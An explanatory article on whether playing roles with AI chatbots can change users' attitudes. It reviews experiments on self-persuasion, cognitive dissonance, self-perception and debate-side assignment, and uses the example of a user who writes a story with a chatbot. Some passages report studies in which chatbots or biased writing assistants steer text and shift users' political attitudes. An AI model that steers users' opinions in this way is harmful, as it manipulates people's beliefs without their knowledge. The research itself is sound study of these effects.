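# Can playing a role with an AI change the player's own attitudes?

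## What does it mean for a role to change the person who plays it?

Role enactment is speaking, writing or acting as someone who holds a given position or identity, whether or not one shares it. Actors do this, and so do school debaters when they are assigned a side they disagree with. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether people who act out a view they reject come to partly hold it. When the change comes from arguments or statements that the person produced, they call it self-persuasion. People can now enact roles at any hour with chatbots, which are programs that generate conversation using a large language model. They argue assigned positions against chatbots, play characters opposite them and write fiction with them. Most experiments on how this affects users date from 2025 and 2026.

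Mara, an invented user, thinks her country should admit more refugees. For three weeks she writes a story with a chatbot about a port town in wartime. Her character is Oskar, the harbourmaster, who wants to turn the refugee ships away. The chatbot generates all the other characters, such as a ship's captain, a doctor and the town council. Mara writes about forty speeches for Oskar, and when she gets stuck she uses a line or two that the chatbot suggests. A month after the story ends, she has to vote in a real referendum on refugee admissions. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) found many people building stories of this kind on Character.AI, a platform of user-made characters with over 20 million active users.

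### What could be different afterwards

Mara could come away with different beliefs, a different attitude, different values or different behaviour, and these need not move together.

A belief is a judgement about how likely it is that something has a certain property. Mara might now think it more likely that new arrivals push up rents. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes*, the opening chapter of a handbook, point out that people can check at least some beliefs against the world, such as the belief that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius. Few attitudes can be checked this way. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy or a group. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, a chapter in a different handbook, describe it as a summary that can draw on thoughts, feelings, memories and a person's view of their own past behaviour.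 Mara's attitude to refugee admissions is how good or bad she finds them overall.

Values are broader than attitudes. Schwartz (2022) describes them as desirable goals that apply across situations and that people rank against each other. This standard theory lists ten basic values, including security and universalism, which covers concern for the welfare of others. Most attitudes involve more than one value, and attitudes to refugee policy involve both of these. Mara could turn against a particular admissions scheme without changing how she ranks her values, perhaps because she now thinks the scheme treats refugees badly. Her answer about one policy is therefore weak evidence of a change in values. If she now ranked security higher, her views on policing, schools and where she wants to live should also change.

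Behaviour is what she does, in this case how she votes. It can differ surprisingly widely from attitude. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1934 study by LaPiere, who compared what American hotel and restaurant owners said about serving a young couple from China with what they did when such a couple arrived. The owners' stated attitudes were far more negative than their conduct.

Suppose Mara rates refugee admissions lower ten minutes after the last scene than she did three weeks earlier. Her evaluation may have changed for good, or she may just be gloomy because the last scene was a shipwreck, or she may still be answering as Oskar. Albarracin and colleagues also explain that people sometimes retrieve an evaluation from memory and sometimes form one on the spot from whatever is on their mind, and that the word "attitude" covers both. So Mara's rating could be sincere and still fade as she stops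 thinking about the story.

Researchers can reduce the Oskar problem by marking when the role ends. In *Oxytocin predicts positive affect gains in a role-play interaction*, participants put on a hat to answer questions as a fictional person and took it off to "become yourself again", in the words of the instructions. Chatbot users get no such cue, so a researcher must at least ask Mara to answer as herself.

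Researchers can check whether a change fades by waiting and asking again. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2022) did this with a milder exercise than playing a part. It built on *Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir), which had proposed that merely imagining another person shifts how people see themselves. Participants rated themselves in a situation, imagined another person in it, and then considered themselves again. Their accounts of their own memories moved towards the other person's, and the shift was still there 48 hours later, which suggests that the exercise changed more than the part of the self active at that moment. But this result concerns memories of one's own life, and two days is much shorter than Mara's month.

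### Arguing, playing and co-writing

"Role-play with an AI" covers at least three activities, and the user puts something different into each.

In an assigned argument, the user argues one side and the AI argues the other. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about issues such as voting by mail, most of them with a chatbot and some in an essay written alone. Some were assigned to defend their own view, and others to do counter-attitudinal advocacy, which is arguing for a position one disagrees with. A person who plays devil's advocate against a chatbot therefore spends the session reading good arguments for what they already think.

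In character play, the user supplies a character's lines, choices and motives, while the AI generates the other characters and much of what happens to them. The play may involve little formal argument. The user often directs the story as well. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes young people on Character.AI typing dialogue in quotation marks and instructions to the narrator in italics.

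In co-writing, a user and an AI produce a single text. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which people write short stories about their own lives in a future shaped by some policy. In one version, a participant finds that the next specialist appointment is 14 months away because the government has cut the grants that train specialists. The participant writes for about six minutes, and at every pause the system offers a continuation, which the participant can accept with the Tab key. Over 23,496 such interactions, the AI mostly contributed concrete detail, while the participants contributed the first-person perspective and the emotion. This division was partly built in, because the researchers had barred the AI from attributing thoughts or feelings to the participant. The participants wrote as themselves, so co-writing does not always involve playing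 a role.

Mara does all three. As Oskar, she argues in front of the council and lives through the siege, and some of her sentences began as the chatbot's. That makes it hard to say which words are her own. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to take them had become a central part of the work, leaving less room for thinking up ideas and phrasing them, yet the writers still felt in full control. There is no good reason to assume that approving a speech affects Mara in the same way as composing one, even though the results look identical on the page.

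### Four sources of change

If Mara's attitude does shift, at least four things could have shifted it.

One is her own words, since she composed forty speeches for closing the port. Another is identification, which means taking on a character's viewpoint, goals and feelings while reading, playing or writing. She has done this with Oskar, fearing for the town on his behalf. Identification usually comes with narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. *Does the Story Matter?* (2025) summarises a model in which the two together lower resistance. An absorbed person argues back less and is less inclined to avoid ideas they would reject outside the story.

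The text also gives Mara information. The doctor played by the chatbot may mention how many beds the hospital has, or what happened in a real port during a real war, and Mara may believe it whether or not it is true. The AI can steer the text too, which means pushing it in one direction, by design or not. For example, every town in the story that opens its harbour might burn. Steering can happen without a story. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which autocomplete suggestions that leaned one way shifted writers' attitudes.

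Only Mara's own words and her identification with Oskar are effects of enacting a role. If she had instead read the finished story, or asked the chatbot for the case against admitting refugees, she would still have received the information and the slant, but the forty speeches would not have been hers. Readers identify with characters too, so the role accounts only for any extra identification that comes from voicing Oskar instead of reading him.

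Ordinary persuasion by a chatbot can be strong even without a role. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on a political issue, with no roles to play. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. So a talkative, well-informed ship's doctor could change Mara's mind without Oskar's help.

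People can easily mistake the effect of a chatbot's arguments for the effect of playing a role. Zhu and colleagues found that, immediately after debating a chatbot, people who had defended their own opinion moved further towards the other side than people who had argued for that other side. The gap was small, but it ran against the idea that people persuade themselves by arguing for a view. The likeliest explanation, which the researchers also give, is that the people defending their own opinion heard the chatbot's arguments against it.

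The four sources may overlap in practice. If identification makes people argue back less, playing Oskar may matter mainly because it makes the player more receptive to the doctor's facts. That would still be an effect of the role, since the same facts would have less effect on someone who was not playing. Distinguishing the sources also has practical value. An accurate and even-handed chatbot solves most of the problem if the chatbot's facts and slant cause all of the change, but if Mara's own speeches cause it, she could change her mind even with a perfectly neutral partner.

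### How an experiment separates them

Mara's before-and-after ratings can't show whether the role changed her view, because other events during those three weeks could have changed it too. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher recruits 400 people who share her view and asks them to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they support turning refugee ships away. The researcher randomly assigns half of them to voice the harbourmaster for an hour and the other half, the control group, to write an unrelated story with the same chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again.

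| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced the harbourmaster | 30 | 38 |
| Wrote an unrelated story | 30 | 33 |

The group that wrote the harbourmaster story rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 3 without any harbourmaster, perhaps because people chosen for their low scores tend to score a little higher the next time. Because a lottery assigned people to the groups, the groups should differ on average only in the story they wrote, which leaves 5 points for the harbourmaster story.

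Whether 5 points is a lot depends on how much individual scores vary. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of that variation. If the SD here is 20, the effect size is (38 − 33) / 20 = 0.25, which researchers write as d = 0.25 or 0.25 SD. The average role-player would then score higher than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With 200 people in each group, the plausible range for the true difference runs from about 1 point to 9. With 20 in each, it would run from about −7 to 17, which is too wide to show whether role-playing raised or lowered scores.

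Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It guards against chance findings, since a researcher who tests twenty outcomes at the usual 5% threshold will on average find one "effect" where none exists. It also keeps failed predictions visible. For example, Zhu and colleagues preregistered the prediction that arguing against one's own view would do more to narrow the gap between people's opinions of their own side and of the other, but they found the opposite (d = 0.21).

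Some of the 5 points might be a demand effect, a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the study is looking for. People who have just spent an hour playing a harbourmaster can probably guess the purpose. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. The average shift towards the hypothesis was 0.21 on a measure nearly identical to d, which would account for most of the 0.25 above. But the results varied widely, and in some settings the cues would be expected to push answers the opposite way. Online studies seem less affected. In the three experiments of *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), with 2,254 participants,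 telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but not their answers. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which draws on more than 12,000 participants, also argues that online survey experiments are robust to the problem. None of these people had been playing a character, so the findings may not apply to role-play. To limit demand effects, Zhu and colleagues described their study as data collection for AI training and revealed its purpose only at the end.

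The size of the measured effect depends on the control group. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who co-wrote with an AI about an issue with two other groups. One read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the other co-wrote with the AI about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. People who co-wrote about science funding cuts felt the risk was closer to their own lives, by 0.36 SD compared with the readers and 0.80 SD compared with those who wrote about something irrelevant. The choice of control group therefore more than doubled the measured effect. The differences in support for science funding itself were only 0.16 and 0.10 SD, and the smaller one could be due to chance.

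Neither comparison isolates the effect of a person's own words, because the readers had a different story with different facts. To test this in Mara's case, the researcher would need a second person, chosen at random, to read her finished story without writing anything. Both would encounter the same doctor and the same burning towns, so a difference in their attitudes afterward would suggest that playing Oskar had an effect. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the story developed around Mara's interests, not the reader's.

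## Does arguing an assigned position change what people believe?

Arguing an assigned position usually moves people slightly towards it. Irving Janis and Bert King found this in 1954 with an experiment close to the one Mara's case calls for, in which one person argues a position and another only takes it in. They had noticed that debaters often drifted towards positions they had at first opposed. They also knew of a 1921 report that an Army public-speaking course had improved its students' attitudes.

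### Speaking, listening and reading aloud

Janis and King asked students to estimate how many commercial cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when there would be a cure for the common cold. About a month later, some students gave a talk from an outline that argued for a particular answer, while others listened. Then everyone estimated again. *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude*, Joseph's 1970 thesis reviewing the early studies, reports that the speakers' estimates changed significantly more than the listeners' on cinemas and meat. On the common cold, both groups' estimates changed about equally, but speaking seemed to increase confidence in the new estimate among students who had changed theirs.

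Both groups encountered the same arguments, so new information can't explain why the speakers moved further on two of the topics. But hardly anyone has a stake in the number of cinemas three years from now, and a student who has never thought about the meat supply has no settled view to defend. The answers are also forecasts, so they are beliefs rather than attitudes. Mara's opinion on refugees is connected to her values and her vote, so it may move less.

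Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, points out that three theories of attitude change make competing predictions about how role-playing compares with passive exposure as an issue becomes more important to people. The 1954 research can't show which prediction is right because it used dull topics.

A student who talks from an outline both makes up sentences and says them aloud. To separate the two, King and Janis (1956) compared people who improvised a talk with people who read a script aloud, and found that the improvisers' opinions changed more. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) took both studies to show that improvising a speech for a view one rejects moves private opinion towards it, "at least under some conditions". If making up the words matters more than saying them, the lines Mara writes for Oskar should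 affect her more than the ones she borrows from the chatbot.

Not every study found an advantage for improvising. In his doctoral dissertation, *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, Little (1972) had students improvise a speech against their own view in one experiment and a letter in another, while comparison groups just read the material. Overall, the improvisers changed their attitudes no more than the readers did. They changed more in one condition of the letter experiment, where students were told to think of counterarguments, but Little tested many combinations of conditions, so that exception could be due to chance. After seeing the results, he suggested that improvising has an advantage only when the person behind the exercise seems to have good intentions.

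Little's null result counts for more than an ordinary one would, because journals tend to publish experiments that work, while a dissertation like Little's is kept whatever the result. It is hard to know how many similar failures from those decades were never published.

### Defending one's own side or the opposite one

In the experiments described so far, the comparison group had no side to argue. Researchers can also assign everyone a side at random, so that some people argue for the view they already hold and others argue against it. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, did this with psychology students at Ohio State University. They argued about whether a college education should be general or prepare students for a particular career, an issue they had reason to care about.

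The students first said which kind they preferred. Greenwald then arbitrarily assigned each of them a side and told them to prepare to write essays for it. Next, they judged whether each of ten short arguments was valid, five meant to support each side. They then gave their opinion again, without ever writing the essays, on a scale from 0 to 20, where higher scores favoured career preparation.

Their opinions shifted anyway. Among the 28 students who had preferred a general education, those who expected to defend it ended at 6.9 on average, and those who expected to argue for career preparation ended at 10.2. Among the 22 who had preferred career preparation, the averages were 14.1 for those who expected to defend it and 13.1 for those who expected to argue against it. Across both groups, the assignment made a difference of about 0.6 SD. With only 50 students, the plausible range is roughly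 0.1 to 1.1, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large.

When students judged the ten arguments, those who expected to defend their own view accepted the arguments for it and rejected many of those against it, as people generally do. Those who expected to argue the opposite side accepted about as many arguments for one side as for the other. Their opinions moved somewhat towards the opposite side, but they did not convert to it.

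Greenwald worried that the students had guessed what he expected to find. In an earlier version with 66 students, he had asked them to judge the arguments in light of the essay they were going to write, which could easily have led them to favour the assigned side. In the version described above, he told them to judge each argument on its merits, whichever side it supported. The effect on their judgements weakened but remained, and he suspected that a demand effect had inflated the earlier result. The effect on opinion was about as large in both versions (0.5 and 0.6 SD). This is mildly reassuring, though students in both versions could still have guessed that he expected their opinions to change.

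People assigned to defend their own view are not a neutral baseline for people assigned to argue against theirs, because defending a view can also change it. A difference between the two groups could mean that the people arguing against their own view softened, that the people defending theirs hardened, or both. Defenders can also become more moderate. *Meta-Cognition Predicts Attitude Depolarization and Intentions to Engage With the Opposition* reports that, in two studies with 276 and 495 participants, this tended to happen among people who argued for their own opinion and felt unsure of how well they had done it.

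### Evidence from debating competitions

All of these experiments had small samples, and the participants were mostly students with no particular skill at arguing. They faced no consequences for answering carelessly or giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) avoids much of this by studying international debating competitions, where the organisers already assign people to sides by lottery.

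The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions. Two took place in person in Munich and Rotterdam in 2019, and two took place online during the pandemic, run from Amsterdam and the London School of Economics. The debates covered 19 motions, such as whether to regret the EU's introduction of free movement or whether states should pay for geoengineering. Debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour. They completed surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing, and after the debate but before the results.

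The researchers measured three things. First, they asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. One statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen area, which would support the case against free movement. Second, they measured confidence in the assigned side by asking how likely it was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. They excluded the debater's own room to separate confidence in the case from confidence in one's own skill. Third, debaters divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that favoured a side of the motion, such as a group campaigning for free movement.

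For the belief and confidence questions, honesty paid. Each answer gave the debater a chance of winning a prize, equal to

1 − (R − r/100)²

where r is the probability the debater reported, in per cent, and R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Take a debater who privately thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true. If she reports 60, her chance of the prize is 0.84 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false, which by her own lights averages 0.76. If she exaggerates and reports 80, the average drops to 0.72. Under this formula the best report is always the one she believes.

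At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, debaters who would later argue for a motion held the same factual beliefs as those who would argue against it. Fifteen minutes of preparation was enough to make their beliefs differ. The table shows how much more the debaters arguing for a motion favoured it than those arguing against it did.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | The same gap in SD | Gap after the debate |
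|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 0.23 | 7.9 points |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 steps | 0.05 | 0.20 steps |

The donation gap measured before the debate could easily have arisen by chance, but the other gaps are unlikely to have. The confidence figures also exaggerate the debate's polarising effect, because the researchers repeated the confidence question only at the online competitions, where the gap was already 6.9 points before the debate.

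Guesses about a survey result or about who will win in the next room are beliefs. Giving money to a cause is the measure closest to an attitude, and it moved least. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), a first report on two of the competitions, reported a shift in donations. In the full data, the shift before the debate appears at the two in-person competitions but not at the online ones. The researchers suspect that online debaters paid little attention to the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated. This explanation is plausible and fits the small gap after the debate, when people had more time, but the researchers came up with it after the result didn't hold up.

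Debaters whose politics matched the motion favored it by 0.38 of a step more than the others did, several times the effect of having to argue for it. For factual beliefs, the assigned side made a bigger difference than politics, 7.2 points compared with 4.6, after fifteen minutes with a randomly chosen brief. Politics would probably divide the general public more, since these debaters were a fairly liberal group.

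Each figure in the table is the gap between people arguing for a motion and people arguing against it, so it combines the movement of both sides. Judges at the online competitions, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions, and their average fell between those of the two sides. The researchers concluded that both sides had moved about equally. Arguing a side therefore shifted factual beliefs by roughly 3 or 4 points, or about 0.13 SD, compared with not arguing at all. This estimate also includes debaters assigned a side they already agreed with, so it does not isolate the effect of arguing against one's own view.

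### What remains after hearing the other side

An hour of good opposing arguments did not noticeably narrow the gaps between the two camps, although debaters did learn from their opponents. At the online competitions, the number of arguments they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The study was probably large enough to detect a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, but it could have missed a smaller reduction.

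The exchange of arguments did bring left-leaning and right-leaning debaters closer together. They disagreed about the facts by 4.6 points before the debates and by only 1.4 afterwards. Debaters assigned by lottery to opposite sides did not converge. The researchers' explanation is that debaters spent the whole hour working for their assigned side, while many of them were arguing against their own politics. If that is right, hearing the other side's arguments does little to change people's views while they are still trying to win the debate.

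The tournaments lasted two days, and the researchers could not contact the debaters afterwards. In the online competitions, though, they repeated the factual questions from the first survey at the end of the preliminary rounds. The gap was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates, even though everyone had argued at least one unrelated motion in between. This was a fairly hard test, because debaters who remembered their answers from the first survey might well have repeated them to be consistent. However, the follow-up covered only one day.

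The debaters were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In an ordinary laboratory, participants may suspect that the experimenter chose their side because it is the right one, and if the experimenter stresses that the choice was random, they may wonder why. At a debating competition, everyone knows that the draw is random and nobody finds it strange. Only 19% of the debaters guessed something close to the purpose of the study, and leaving them out did not weaken the results.

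At the online competitions, the researchers varied the prize at random between 5 and 50 euros, which provides a further check on whether debaters' stated beliefs were sincere. Debaters who were merely staying in role or being helpful should have answered more candidly when the prize was ten times larger, but the gap in factual beliefs hardly changed. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, which could be due to chance or could mean that some of the confidence was for show. The factual beliefs look sincere, and they cost debaters about 2 euros in expected winnings on a 50-euro question, compared with the judges.

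### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with those of seven earlier papers in which people negotiated a wage, argued a mock lawsuit, recommended a product for commission or tried to convince others that they had done well on a test. The average effect in those papers was 0.87 standard deviations, while the average across the three measures in the debates was 0.18, about a fifth as large.

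The seven earlier results range from 0.11 to 1.52, and their tasks have little in common beyond a reason to persuade somebody, so their average of 0.87 is not a reliable measure of the effect in the laboratory. Selective publication has probably also raised the average. The researchers knew of an exact repetition of only one of the seven, a 1995 experiment in which 94 participants were to argue one side of a lawsuit. Those who learned their side before reading the case formed a more self-serving view of a fair settlement than those who learned it afterwards. The repetition found the same bias at about half the size. The researchers also suspect that laboratory experimenters pick topics on which people's opinions have room to change, which the debating organisers had no reason to do.

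The effect of arguing an assigned position varied widely across the 19 topics in Schwardmann and colleagues' study. On hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was 0.83 SD, more than three times the average. On seizing empty homes during a housing shortage, it was −0.28 SD, so the debaters leaned away from the side they had to defend. Single-topic figures are noisy, but the researchers estimate that about 60% of the variation in factual beliefs between debates reflects real differences rather than chance. Topics that moved factual beliefs did not reliably move confidence or donations. Most experiments in this literature test only one issue, so a sound experiment could find a large effect, a small one or none, depending on the issue chosen.

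Practice seems to narrow the gap in factual beliefs, which was about 10 points among debaters with less than the typical number of years in the sport and about 4 points among the more experienced. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the more experienced debaters may differ in other ways. They still became just as overconfident in their side as the less experienced debaters did.

Knowing about the effect evidently isn't enough to prevent it, since people familiar with competitive debating expect it and debaters are still affected. The researchers asked the judges to predict how far apart the two camps would be. For factual beliefs at the online competitions, the judges predicted a gap of 10.5 points, and the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was almost exactly right.

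The best guess from a single debate is that someone in Mara's position would change her factual beliefs about refugees slightly, and perhaps show no measurable change in whether she would give money to help them. But debaters at these competitions draw a new side for every motion, and none of them defended the same position for three weeks. Schwardmann and colleagues leave open what happens when people argue the same side for much longer, as members of a political party do.

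## Why would saying something make a person believe it?

Like the tournament debaters, Mara speaks for a view she may not hold, but she chose her part, plays a fictional character, and is talking to a chatbot. How far the debating results apply to her depends on why speaking for a view changes a person's mind. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, and more than one could be right.

### Discomfort at the contradiction

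The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, such as "I said X" and "I believe not-X". Festinger and Carlsmith proposed that people feel this discomfort when they say the opposite of what they believe, but feel less of it if they had a good reason to say it, such as a large payment or a threat. Without such a reason, they can't take back the words, but they can reduce the discomfort by changing the belief to match them.

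They treated the amount of dissonance as a function of

D / (D + C)

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with the statement, and C is the total weight of the thoughts that justify it. Suppose D is 4. If a small payment gives C a weight of 1, the ratio is 0.8, and if a large payment raises C to 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. This leads to a surprising prediction. Once the payment is big enough to get people to speak at all, paying them more should make them believe their own words less.

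In the experiment, male students at Stanford University spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and unloading them, and another half hour giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter told some of them that his assistant couldn't come in, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a woman secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. The other students told her nothing. An interviewer, supposedly from a separate survey of the department's experiments, then asked everyone how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

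Students who had told her nothing gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who got $20 averaged −0.05, and those who got $1 averaged +1.35. The $1 group also seemed keener to take part in a similar experiment, though that difference could be due to chance.

Janis and King's rival explanation was that people convince themselves by thinking up arguments. In that case, the students paid $1 might for some reason have argued harder. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly taped the conversations to check this. Raters who didn't know what each student had been paid judged the $20 students slightly more persuasive, if anything.

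The experiment had only 20 students in each group after the researchers dropped 11 of the original 71. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group. Some had guessed the purpose, but others had refused the job or admitted to the woman that the tasks were boring. Students who refused or admitted this were probably the least likely to talk themselves into enjoying the tasks, so leaving them out could have made the effect of the $1 payment look larger than it was.

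Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. Someone who is ordered to write an essay can use the order as an excuse for having written it. Reminding them that they may refuse removes that excuse and should increase the dissonance. Dozens of experiments reported this result, and one review put the average effect at d = 0.81.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a much larger test with 4,898 students across 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The main analysis included 3,822 of them. They based the test on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and found a very large effect (d = 2.40).

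In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told one group to start writing. The experimenter told another group that taking part was completely up to them, waited for them to agree aloud and had them sign a form. A control group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write.

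| Group | Support for the fee rise afterwards (1 to 9) | Increase since an earlier survey | Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the rise, free to refuse | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.13 |
| Argued for the rise, told to write | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.16 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.87 |

Free choice made no difference to how much students changed their attitudes (d = −0.03, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.04). This was despite students who received the reminder feeling much freer to decline than those who didn't (6.5 versus 4.4 on a 9-point scale).

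Students who freely argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to the rise than those who wrote about other policies (d = 0.26, with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.34), and the effect did not vary detectably between laboratories. The difference was about half a point on the 9-point scale, and the average student still firmly opposed the rise. This result is probably the best available estimate of how much writing one short essay against one's own view changes that view.

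The essay writers also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group, as dissonance theory predicts. But those who felt worst ended up less favourable to higher fees, and discomfort did not statistically account for the change in attitude. These results count against the theory's claim that discomfort drives the change. They don't rule it out, because students reported their discomfort only after giving their opinion, and those who had changed their minds may already have felt relieved.

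Critics replied that the students who had simply received instructions rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that the "low choice" groups in nine earlier experiments felt even freer, yet the researchers still took their results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. This is only a correlation, and students with strong views may have both felt less free and been less likely to change their minds.

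The older evidence is also weaker than its volume suggests. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier experiments of this type. None was preregistered, and all but four averaged fewer than 35 people per group. With ten people per group, a difference normally has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. If mainly significant results were published, the literature could therefore show large effects even if the true effect were small or zero.

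The replication counts most against later versions of the theory, in which people must feel responsible for what they said. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) pointed out that researchers had gradually redefined dissonance to include personal responsibility, so some of the early evidence no longer bore on the theory. Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the essay effect may still support Festinger's original idea, which needed only an inconsistency. But an order gives people a reason for having written the essay, so even in the original formula it should raise C and reduce the attitude change. The replication fits the original idea only if a polite instruction from an experimenter is hardly a reason at all.

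### Inferring an attitude from one's own behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that discomfort isn't needed to explain the change. In his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's, by looking at what they did and asking whether the circumstances explain it. Someone who heard a student praise a dull task would conclude that he had quite liked it if he was paid $1, but that he wanted the money if he was paid $20. If the student reasons about himself in the same way, that would explain the 1959 results without any inner conflict.

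The two theories differ on people with strong views. In dissonance theory, a stronger view sharpens the contradiction and increases the pressure to resolve it. People who already know what they think have little need to infer it from their behaviour, so self-perception theory predicts the largest effect when views are weak or vague.

Vaidis and colleagues treat their essay writers' discomfort as evidence against Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't involve discomfort. This seems too quick, since people could feel uncomfortable and separately draw conclusions from what they had written. The result on free choice is a bigger problem for the theory. An essay written on orders is weak evidence of its author's opinions, so students who felt free to refuse should have inferred more about their own opinions from what they wrote, but they didn't.

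Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) by giving people false evidence of their own opinions. They ran two experiments at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. Each person rated 12 political statements on a tablet by marking a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement proposed moving control of schools from municipalities back to the state. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four marks to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out the position on the screen, while the other half also explained why they held it.

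People noticed and corrected about half of the false answers and accepted the rest as their own. Those in the explaining group even gave reasons for these opinions, which they had never expressed. Everyone rated the same issues again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

| Where people accepted a false answer | Shift towards it after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
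|---|---|---|
| Only read it out | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

These numbers overstate the effect of a false answer on people in general, because participants with strong, confident opinions were more likely to spot the switch and drop out of the comparison. A fairer comparison is between all the false answers, noticed or not, and the answers the tablet left unchanged. Opinions still clearly moved, by 12 or 13 points after a few minutes and by about 5 to 7 after a week. But explaining the false answers added only about 3 points, which could be due to chance, so that extra effect is less certain than it appears in the table.

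The week-long shift is still impressive for an exercise that took minutes. Some of it may come from people trying to repeat the answer they remembered giving. Strandberg and colleagues similarly suggest that participants compromise between their memories of the real answer and the false one.

They also point out an important difference from ordinary role-playing experiments, in which participants know that the position isn't theirs. Mara knows this too. Nobody has told her that she once opposed admitting refugees, so a false belief about her past opinions can affect her only if she confuses Oskar's opinions with her own. A month later, for example, she might remember a point about housing but forget that she made it up for Oskar.

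### Looking for reasons

Janis and his colleagues called their explanation "biased scanning". People who have to argue for a position search their memory for points in its favour and invent new ones. While searching, they consider these points with an open mind, because someone who needs an argument has a reason not to dismiss it. Some of the points then strike them as good. This explanation doesn't require people to feel discomfort or draw any conclusion about themselves.

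Self-persuasion fits the fee experiment well. Students who have to list arguments for higher fees must look for them whether or not they feel free to refuse, so writing the essay should change their attitudes about equally in both cases. Vaidis and colleagues accept that the students may have persuaded themselves.

Greenwald had tested the open-minded part of the account on its own in his experiment on college education. He later gave the same ten arguments to 48 more students who weren't expecting to argue for anything. He scored everyone's judgements from −10 (all in favour of a general education) to +10 (all in favour of career preparation).

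The two camps' average scores were 5.4 points apart among these extra students, 8.0 points apart among students who expected to defend their own view, and only 1.7 points apart among those who expected to defend the opposite one. Greenwald thought "biased scanning" was a misleading name because preparing to argue the other side had removed most of the usual bias. The extra students took part later and were not randomly assigned, so the comparison with them is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups that expected to argue.

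The students never wrote their essays, so they had made no statement to feel uncomfortable about and had no behaviour to draw conclusions from. Greenwald granted that they could have felt some dissonance in advance, but open-mindedness is the simpler explanation.

He also suggested that an open mind may help only with new information, because people already have answers ready for the arguments they know. If so, playing Oskar for an hour should do little to change the views of someone who has followed the refugee debate for years, unless the story raises a consideration that is new to her.

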